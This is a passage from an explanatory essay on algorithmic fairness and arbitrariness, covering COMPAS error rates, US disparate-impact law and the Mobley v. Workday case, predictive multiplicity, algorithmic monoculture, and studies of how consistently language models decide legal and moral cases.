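A high-risk mark is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get one in Group 1 as in Group 2. If a mark means 60 days in jail, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 10.5 days in Group 1 and 2.6 days in Group 2.

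To reduce the false positive rate in Group 1 to 4.4% while keeping *PPV* at 80%, the designers would have to let the program miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. If they could keep it missing only 30%, *PPV* in Group 1 would rise to 94%, so the same mark would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

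A defender of COMPAS could say that unequal error rates don't show it held anyone to a different standard. If it marks everyone whose estimated risk exceeds the same threshold, a group with more people above that threshold will also contain more mistakes. This is a fair reply to a charge of favouritism, but it doesn't explain why people who would not have reoffended should be worse off because they belong to a group with a high base rate of reoffending. The base rate may also be misleading, because police who watch one neighbourhood more closely will record more of the offences committed there.

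### Discrimination without intent

American discrimination law divides claims in a similar way. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

Even disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. In *Spirt*, a 1982 case, a pension administrator used mortality tables to set payments, so women, who live longer on average, received lower payments than men. The administrator had no apparent wish to hurt women, but a federal appeals court held that the practice violated the ban on sex discrimination at work.

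The Supreme Court went further in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had openly kept black workers in its lowest-paid department until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. It then required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out, and made applicants for better jobs pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same work well without a diploma.

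The company applied the same requirements to everyone, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It was also paying most of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Supreme Court did not dispute the company's good intentions but ruled against it, holding that good intentions could not justify requirements unrelated to people's ability to do the job.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes. A case has up to three steps:

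1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing *business necessity*, meaning that the practice is related to the job and the business needs it.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative* that would also meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, and many more men than women pass the test. If the work involves lifting that much every day, the employer has a good defence. But the employer may still lose at the third step if a cheap trolley could do the lifting. Age cases are easier for employers, who need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

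### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), federal agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority and reassess pending investigations and lawsuits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that agencies must also consider asking courts to lift remedies that earlier victims won.

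A president cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, but they have lost much of the help they might have had from federal investigators. The order weakens the doctrine more under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers schools, hospitals and other bodies that receive federal money. There the doctrine depends on regulations. The order directs the attorney general to repeal or amend them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them.

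State law has become more important as a result, although the National Association of Realtors points out that the order also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

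### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules for hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate-impact claims continue (Law and the Workplace, 2024). His federal case would have ended with that ruling if the law had required intent.

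Workday had argued that it only sold software and that employers made the decisions. At the hearing, Judge Lin tested this argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers don't know, so they have no intent to discriminate, and if the vendor were exempt too, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people to do that job.

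Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). But a program that never receives information about people's health could still mark them down for employment gaps caused by medical leave. One of the other plaintiffs alleges this, and in June 2026 Lin let her disability claim proceed. Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including those of applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. That law could therefore affect hiring across the country. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, that Workday's liability under it does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

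Proving the claims is harder. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

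Whether applicants all faced the same system has become a central dispute. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let people over 40 join the age claim as a group because they had allegedly all faced a single system. More than 15,000 have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to break up the group. Workday argued that most members had no evidence its AI had ever assessed them. It also opposed a separate request to let applicants sue over race, sex, age and disability, saying that two companies had built the tools using different data and that each employer configured them separately.

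If Workday is right, the applicants may have to sue one by one. But a vendor that makes this argument can hardly also tell applicants that everyone got the same rule. Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantaged anyone.

### Should liability require intent?

The case for not requiring proof of intent is especially strong when a learned model makes the decision. A model has no motives for a court to examine, and its developers may not know what patterns it has learned. If they were liable only for intentional discrimination, they would have little legal reason to look for a disparity and some reason to avoid looking. The business necessity test also requires an employer to give a reason for its rule, which Duke Power lacked for its diploma requirement.

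Opponents reply that the disparate-impact doctrine encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability* reports that Trump's order says the doctrine "mandates, rather than proscribes, discrimination". An employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its choices until it hires from each group at similar rates, rejecting people who would otherwise have got the job.

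New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because very few black candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well. The Court ruled that fear of a disparate-impact claim did not excuse this without strong evidence that the city would have been liable.

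The employer may also have done nothing to create the disparity. Duke Power did not run North Carolina's segregated schools, and an employer today may see unequal test scores that began in childhood. But a company that didn't cause an inequality may still have no good reason to make it worse. The doctrine handles this fairly well in principle, because an employer may keep a test it needs. But small employers may find it expensive to prove that need, and some will abandon useful tests to avoid the risk.

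The law requires an employer to justify a significant disparity, not to satisfy every measure of fairness. A defence based on business necessity may succeed even if some groups do worse. Chouldechova's result that no program can satisfy every measure when base rates differ therefore doesn't add another objection.

### Fairness or legitimacy?

All these arguments compare how different groups fare. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) thinks this comparison has drawn attention away from larger questions. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score those people might be unable to understand or challenge, and equal error rates would not make that legitimate.

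Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people who pose that high a risk. If they are right, both groups in the COMPAS-style table would still have a complaint even if their error rates were balanced.

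Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness a category error because people experience the decisions of a whole institution, and an algorithm is only part of it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. The disparity was not caused by the scores being more biased than judges, so an audit of the software alone would have missed the cause.

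Narayanan sees a similar problem in hiring. Many vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts how well people will do the job. Journalists found that Retorio, a program that assesses video interviews, gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan thinks such tools demean applicants even if they treat every group alike. The tools are also most common in low-paid work such as retail and call centres, a disparity that an audit of any single tool won't reveal.

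Narayanan acknowledges that concern about discrimination has led to some changes, such as to Facebook's ad targeting system. Discrimination law can also force employers to show that a test works, because they must do so to prove business necessity. But they have to show this only after a claimant proves a disparity between groups. An applicant who lost a job because they didn't have a bookshelf would have no disparate-impact claim if the software rejected every group at the same rate.

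## If an equally good model would have decided otherwise, is the decision arbitrary?

An applicant rejected by hiring software may have a complaint even if she can't show disparate impact. The company that trained the software could have trained an equally accurate model that would have recommended her. *Predictive multiplicity* is the existence of equally accurate models that give different answers about the same person. If the company got one model rather than the other by accident, her rejection seems to be an accident too, even though the software applies one rule to everybody.

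### Why training produces rival models

Accuracy is an average, so two models can have the same accuracy while making mistakes about different people. If one model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 loan applicants and another is wrong about a different 100, both are 90% accurate, but they disagree about 200 people. Training can produce either model for several reasons:

- *Random starts*: many training methods begin with random numbers and adjust them until the predictions fit past cases. A different start can lead to a different rule that fits equally well.
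- *Data samples*: a lender that trained on last year's records would get a somewhat different model from the records of the year before.
- *Design choices*: developers decide which facts to include and what to do when a record is incomplete.

Even minor design choices can affect many people. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) trained models to predict income and changed only the method of filling in missing values. Equally good models disagreed about 14% to 24% of people, depending on the method.

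A company that has installed one of these models can run it on the same application a thousand times and get the same answer. The applicant never sees the models the company might have installed instead.

### Measuring self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a way to measure how much a person's result depends on such accidents. Developers usually have only one set of past records, so they imitate other sets by drawing records from it at random, using some more than once and leaving others out. They then train a model on each resampled set. *Self-consistency* is the chance that two models trained in this way agree about a given person. If *B* models split into *B*₀ that answer no and *B*₁ that answer yes, the estimate is

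self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree.

The ambulance example assumed that the estimates of survival were accurate. Suppose instead that they come from a learned model, and that the service retrains it ten times on resampled records of old calls. Seven of the models would send the ambulance to A and three would send it to B. Self-consistency is then

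1 − (2 × 7 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 42/90 ≈ 0.53.

Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 24 agree and 21 disagree, which gives a score of about 0.53. With many models, the score ranges from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, so a vote of seven to three is near the bottom. The decision still isn't a coin toss, because seven votes out of ten are some reason to think A would gain more, and the service has to send the ambulance to one of them. But it can't tell B's family that any competent version of its software would have made the same choice.

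Self-consistency describes the training process, so a process with a low score can still produce a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A high score doesn't show that the models are right. If the old records understate the danger to callers with a certain accent, all ten models may make the same mistake.

### Coin tosses in the COMPAS data

Cooper and colleagues trained 100 simple models on resampled records of the Florida defendants in the COMPAS data. All 100 made the same prediction about one defendant, but they split about evenly over another, so that defendant's result depended on which model the researchers happened to pick.

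The researchers then trained sets of 101 random forests, a more flexible kind of model. About half of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Predictions were steadier on Old Adult, a set of American census records used to predict income. Most people in it had a self-consistency above 0.9, though the models disagreed more about men than about women.

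To address this, the researchers let the models vote but gave no answer about anyone whose self-consistency fell below a threshold, which they set at 0.75. Meeting it requires about 86 of every 100 models to agree. On COMPAS, random forests would give no answer about almost half of the defendants. Withholding answers prevented many mistakes. On Old Adult, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people set aside, compared with 8% of the rest. But somebody still has to decide the cases set aside, and a tired official may be no more consistent than the models.

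Most of the measured unfairness between groups also disappeared once the team allowed for arbitrariness, leaving error rates equal or nearly equal in almost every task. The team tested data on defendants, income, credit and mortgages, including more than 800,000 mortgage records from New York and Texas. The Old Adult income data was one of two exceptions, but the gap between men's and women's false negative rates still fell from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1. In the COMPAS data on defendants, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was between 1.8 and 3 points. Cooper and colleagues concluded that many earlier findings of unfairness were unreliable because researchers had tested only a few models, whose error rates for each group can vary widely.

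On COMPAS, averaging seems to have mattered more than excluding people, because the gap between the groups' average rates was only 2.1 points before the researchers excluded anyone. The results do not show that the COMPAS program itself was fair, because the team trained its own models on the data and did not test the scores that courts had used. Chouldechova's result still applies, so equal error rates would leave high-risk labels less reliable for one group than the other.

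### More agreement in Catalonia

The worst cases may not be typical. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It predicts whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

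They also calculated the lowest possible agreement among the models. Two yes-or-no models disagree about a person when exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement is greatest when the models spread their mistakes evenly across people. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, the minimum is 54%. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most of their disagreements were about people close to the line between the two predictions.

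Yet the models gave very different weights to the same facts. Two models might make the same prediction about a prisoner but explain it differently. High agreement between the models therefore lets an operator be more confident in a prediction than in any reason the operator gives for it.

Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data, while Singh and Castillo kept the data fixed and searched for different models that fitted it. Singh and Castillo also accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score, which may have ruled out some of the stranger alternatives. Resampling might have lowered the 91%. Even without resampling, around 560 of the 1,881 people would have received different predictions from different models.

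For these people, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the lowest risk score, so that doubt favours the defendant. Compared with the average single model from their initial search, this policy would have wrongly marked about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend, but missed about 77 more who did. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs needless imprisonment against new crimes. The policy also works only when the operator can give everyone the benefit of the doubt, which a transplant service with one liver and many patients can't do.

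### When people make the final decision

Disagreement between models may matter less if a person reads the whole file. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, with scores from 1 to 10. One was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

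The models' scores differed for 73.2% of applicants. When they differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The results were similar for applicants from under-represented minorities and for those who were the first in their families to attend college.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would improve their chances by a quarter. The university also never used the score as a cut-off, and officers had essays and recommendation letters to consider. Virginia judges responded more strongly to algorithmic scores, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee and colleagues cite. Higher scores led to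 longer sentences, although judges were lenient with young defendants.

### Could the law call this arbitrary?

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects randomness in machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. Cooper wants legal scholars to consider all the decisions that the same training process could have produced, whereas they have tended to examine the one a person actually received.

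Comparing equally accurate models fits arbitrariness review well. An agency that can't explain a model's prediction may defend it by showing that the model is usually accurate. That defence supports the decision about a claimant if a hundred equally accurate models agree on it, but if they split evenly, it supports the opposite decision just as well. The agency then has a reason to use *some* model, but no reason for this claimant's result.

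A legislature might reasonably set the driving age at 16 or 17, and a 16-year-old who has to wait is not a victim of arbitrariness. An agency could defend its model as another sharp rule of this kind, but an age limit is public and the 16-year-old can plan around it, whereas nobody announced the random numbers that led a claimant to lose her benefits. Gersen and Vermeule excuse a coin toss when finding the better option would take too much effort, but retraining a small model a hundred times often takes little. An agency that never checked whether the retrained models agreed would have trouble using this excuse, and one that did check could give the doubtful files to an official.

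### Why one arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman accept that a company may have no good reason to choose one of several equally accurate models over the others. They still argue that a single arbitrary refusal does not, in itself, wrong the person refused. They limit this argument to fields such as hiring and lending, where nobody has prescribed the criteria. They consider what a rejected applicant might mean by "arbitrary":

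- *Unpredictable*: she couldn't have known what the employer wanted. This may wrong her if the employer advertised certain criteria and she relied on them, but then the wrong is closer to a broken promise.
- *Not governed by a rule*: this is rarely true of an algorithm. If she means that the rule is too complex to understand, an explanation could help her correct errors or detect discrimination. Those are good reasons to explain a decision, but they don't show that an obscure rule wrongs her.
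- *Made for no reason*: a lottery gives no reason to prefer one applicant to another, but the employer may have a reason for holding a lottery.
- *Bad for the public or for her*: if a lender has a duty to serve either, it does wrong by failing in that duty, whether or not its decision was arbitrary.
- *Bad for the lender itself*: the lender used a method that was poor at finding people who would repay.

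They think people usually mean the last, and that it is an odd complaint. Every method makes mistakes, so one wrong refusal doesn't show that the method is bad. Even if it is bad, the borrower would have to say that the lender owes *her* a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently. A lender should consider her interests, but that doesn't mean it must serve its own interests well.

They think the complaint still fails if it appeals to "treat like cases alike." That appeal claims either that the lender applied its rule unevenly or that the rule fails to pick out the people it was meant to find, and they have already dealt with both claims.

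A critic could say that the borrower doesn't care about the lender's efficiency and may simply think that anyone who refuses her something important owes her a reason. That seems too much to demand of a small employer who likes to hire people who enjoy puns. It is more plausible for a bank whose decision determines whether she can buy a home, but Creel and Hellman would say that her complaint then depends on the importance of the loan, and that she would have much less to complain about if another bank would lend to her.

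### The same mistake everywhere

Applying to another bank may not help if it uses the same software. Creel and Hellman note that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used a single provider, HireVue, to screen applicants. Even rival products may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. Exclusion from most jobs or most credit harms a person enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary model can't provide one. A model that predicts well at least serves the company's aims, but this may still be too weak a reason to shut someone out of a whole sector.

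Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The table compares lenders that share one model with lenders whose models make independent mistakes:

| Out of 1,000 people | Shared model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 300 | 300 |
| Approved by all three lenders | 900 | 729 |
| Given conflicting answers | 0 | 270 |
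| Refused by all three lenders | 100 | 1 |

A shared model is more consistent because every lender gives an applicant the same answer, but it leaves 100 people with no loan instead of one. Independent models give 270 people conflicting answers, but each of them can borrow from at least one lender. Both systems make the same number of mistakes, so sharing a model removes the conflict between lenders by concentrating the wrong refusals on fewer people.

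Real models fall between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the first formal measure of the problem. The measure divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If 20 of the 1,000 borrowers got three refusals, the measure would be 20, because independent mistakes would produce only one such case.

In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues examined the results of commercial systems that process text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they repeatedly found people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. The study covered recognition errors rather than refusals of jobs or loans, but it shows that competing vendors' systems don't necessarily make independent mistakes.

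### Does sharing a model leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. Separate rankings don't protect good candidates either. Someone whom every employer ranks second may get no job if each employer has a different favourite.

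Separate algorithms give more people a chance, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that this doesn't necessarily make them fairer. Candidates differ in merit, so fairness may not require giving everyone a chance. Even if it does, more equal chances aren't always fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

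They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. They argue that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. This is reassuring for someone who can improve her record, but less so for someone whom the algorithm marks down for an old gap in employment, which she can't change.

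Hedden and Raghavan's main argument works better for jobs than for loans. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, but a lender can often lend to everyone who seems likely to repay. They accept that separate algorithms would exclude fewer people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes extra jobs. Lenders may well be able to make the extra loans, so the table's drop from 100 excluded borrowers to one can be real.

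Employers may have their own reason to avoid a shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before. This is because a second firm that uses the shared ranking repeats its errors instead of adding new information about the remaining candidates, as it would with its own method.

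### Does the argument cover public bodies?

Creel and Hellman's defence of isolated arbitrary decisions doesn't apply well to government. A lender may pursue its own aims badly, but a public agency holds its powers for purposes set by law. *State Farm* requires an agency to connect the facts to its choice. By Creel and Hellman's own reasoning, an agency that fails to do this breaches a duty that private employers don't have. A claimant can therefore object to a single arbitrary refusal.

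Their worry about repeated exclusion applies more strongly to public bodies. Someone turned down by one bank can try another, but usually only one agency pays unemployment benefit, so it can shut a person out completely without sharing software with anyone. In the liver scheme, exclusion can repeat over time. A patient whom the model underrates is likely to score too low again when the next liver becomes available, because the same model ranks everyone again.

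### Should some decisions be random?

Creel and Hellman recommend building several good models and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose ten people are well qualified for a job. One model recommends all of them except Alice, and an equally accurate one recommends all except Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer's software instead picks between the two models at random, both candidates get some interviews and accuracy doesn't drop.

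Jain, Creel and Wilson extend the idea in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024), which proposes adding randomness when people use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. They rely partly on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance.

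Choosing at random between models helps only people whom at least one of them would accept. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that structural biases can cause every equally good model to treat some qualified people as risky. A lottery among those models would give these people no chance. Helping them would take better data or a different target for the model to predict.

Random selection also makes decisions unrepeatable, so two identical applicants may get different answers, and an applicant may reapply until she gets the answer she wants. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed lay people, who strongly opposed choosing outcomes at random. But they also strongly opposed relying on one good model and ignoring the rest, as most operators do.

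The case for randomness is weakest when the law entitles people to something. If a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit, the agency must pay her, and a fair chance of payment is no substitute. When a hundred models disagree about whether she qualifies, the agency should find out more about her. A lottery makes more sense when several people have equally good claims and there isn't enough for all of them.

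### Choosing between consistency and diversity

In *Consistently Arbitrary or Arbitrarily Consistent* (2025), Gur-Arieh and Lee try to say when diversity is appropriate and when consistency is. As Ganesh and colleagues summarise their view, diversity is better when a decision depends on values or when many organisations make it. Consistency is better when the question is factual or only one organisation decides, even if that organisation chose its model arbitrarily, because people would otherwise lose trust in it.

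This is sensible advice for the easy cases. Employers can reasonably disagree about what makes a good colleague, so they should not all use the same model. A single tax office that calculates what people earned should give the same answer to everyone with the same records.

The liver scheme is harder, because a single organisation runs it but the decision depends on values. Doctors and patients disagree about how much weight to give to years of life beyond the fifth, and several answers are defensible. Choosing among them at random for each liver would spread the losses more evenly between younger and older patients, but it would also change a patient's place in the queue from one liver to the next for no medical reason. If the service prefers a fixed rule, that rule will place much the same patients last each time, and the service owes them a better reason than the rule's consistency.

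## Do language models decide like cases alike?

A bank that uses an ordinary learned model can expect the same answer each time it enters the same record. It can't count on that with a *language model*, the kind of learned model behind ChatGPT, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Operators who use a language model to make decisions therefore have to show that its answers are repeatable, the most basic form of consistency, before they can say that they applied the same rule to everyone.

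### Why one prompt can get two answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, as *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) explains, so the software picks unlikely words more often. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely word, which should make the output repeatable.

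In practice the output can still vary, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of addition. Requests may also go to servers with slightly different hardware.

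Such tiny differences matter when two words are almost equally likely. If the software picks "however" instead of "therefore", the model builds the rest of its answer on that word, and the verdict may change. A claimant's result could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

### The same case twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 disputes from US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked three language models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature 0. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

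A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models sometimes answered that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Given the same facts, they varied in how they balanced the two sides as well as in the answers they gave.

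Later models appear more consistent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups on the facts of 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When given no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case at least 95% of the time, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 89% to 93% of the time. Two small models did so only 71% and 72% of the time.

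*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral dilemmas. Each model answered each dilemma three times with its extended reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. Within either mode, no model's three verdicts differed on more than 7 dilemmas.

These scores are hard to compare because repeating a question more times gives a model more chances to contradict itself. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time on every question. Twenty answers would all agree about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would call the model unstable on about 46% of the questions. Three answers would all agree about 91% of the time, so Madur would see variation on only about 9%. The dilemmas were also easier than the appeals. In the quicker mode, all five models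 gave the same verdict on 79 of the dilemmas.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was unstable on 28% of the 50 legal questions it answered, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme concluded that it was probably steadier than GPT-4o, even though its temperature was fixed at 1. Repeating a prompt is easy, but Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) report in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* that few earlier studies of bias in language models did it. They tested six models and found that some repeated their answers more consistently than others.

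### The same question in other words

Two people in the same position will usually describe it in different words. Madur wrote ten of the dilemmas in two equivalent versions. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine dilemmas, with and without reasoning. This is encouraging, but with ten pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Reasoning didn't improve consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each matched on all ten pairs without it and on nine with it.

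Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a much larger test with 13 models, using factual and mathematical questions. People who checked a sample of the reworded questions agreed that 92% to 98% of them meant exactly the same thing as the original. GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting results, such as a right answer to one wording and a wrong answer to another, on 8% of the questions in a hard maths test and 30% in a test of factual knowledge. For some small models the share reached 47%. Within one family of models, the larger versions were more consistent, as were versions that reasoned at length before answering.

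Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five points, because new mistakes and new successes largely cancelled out. An operator that monitors only average accuracy would therefore miss most of these changes. A stable average also doesn't help a person who would have won if she had described her case differently.

The wording of a question to a language model matters in court because Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has asked models what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" ordinarily mean. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this use with 138 insurance disputes that depended on the meaning of a word. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under every wording, and five of those came from GPT-4.

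The test was harsh, since some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, though, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems. But with models like these, a lawyer could try several wordings of a question and show the judge the one that gave the most favorable answer.

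An operator can reduce this problem by writing one question and using it for every applicant. It has less control over how the facts are presented, because applicants describe their lives in their own words, and some write more fluently than others.

### Changing a fact that shouldn't matter

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. Starting from 1,100 real judgments, they changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the fact was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. At temperature 0, changing a fact altered the outcome more than 15% of the time on average.

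Some of those outcomes would probably have changed if the researchers had repeated the original prompt, so the 15% doesn't measure only sensitivity to irrelevant facts. Hu and colleagues also checked whether particular facts pushed sentences in one direction. In 14 of 15 models, they found more of these biases than chance would explain. The models generally treated women more leniently when a defendant's sex made a difference, and tended to punish rural defendants more harshly when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

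The models whose answers changed least tended to show more biases, perhaps because random variation makes a bias harder to detect statistically. An operator that removed the variation might therefore have a model that penalised rural defendants more consistently. Newer and larger models did no better than others, but most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning.

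In the moral dilemmas, reasoning seemed to make two of the four models more consistent. Madur wrote ten sets of dilemmas, each with three versions that differed in characteristics such as nationality, race or age. With reasoning, the number of sets in which the verdict varied fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. It stayed at one for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These counts don't show which people fared worse, and ten sets are too few to rank the models. Some characteristics, such as a criminal record, might be relevant to a dilemma, so the tester has to decide which differences should count, as the regulator does when setting the distances in Dwork's formula.

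### The same case, better argued

People who can afford good lawyers present their cases better than people who can't. A decision-maker should listen to both sides, but if the verdict depends too much on the advocates' skill, two people with the same claim will get different results.

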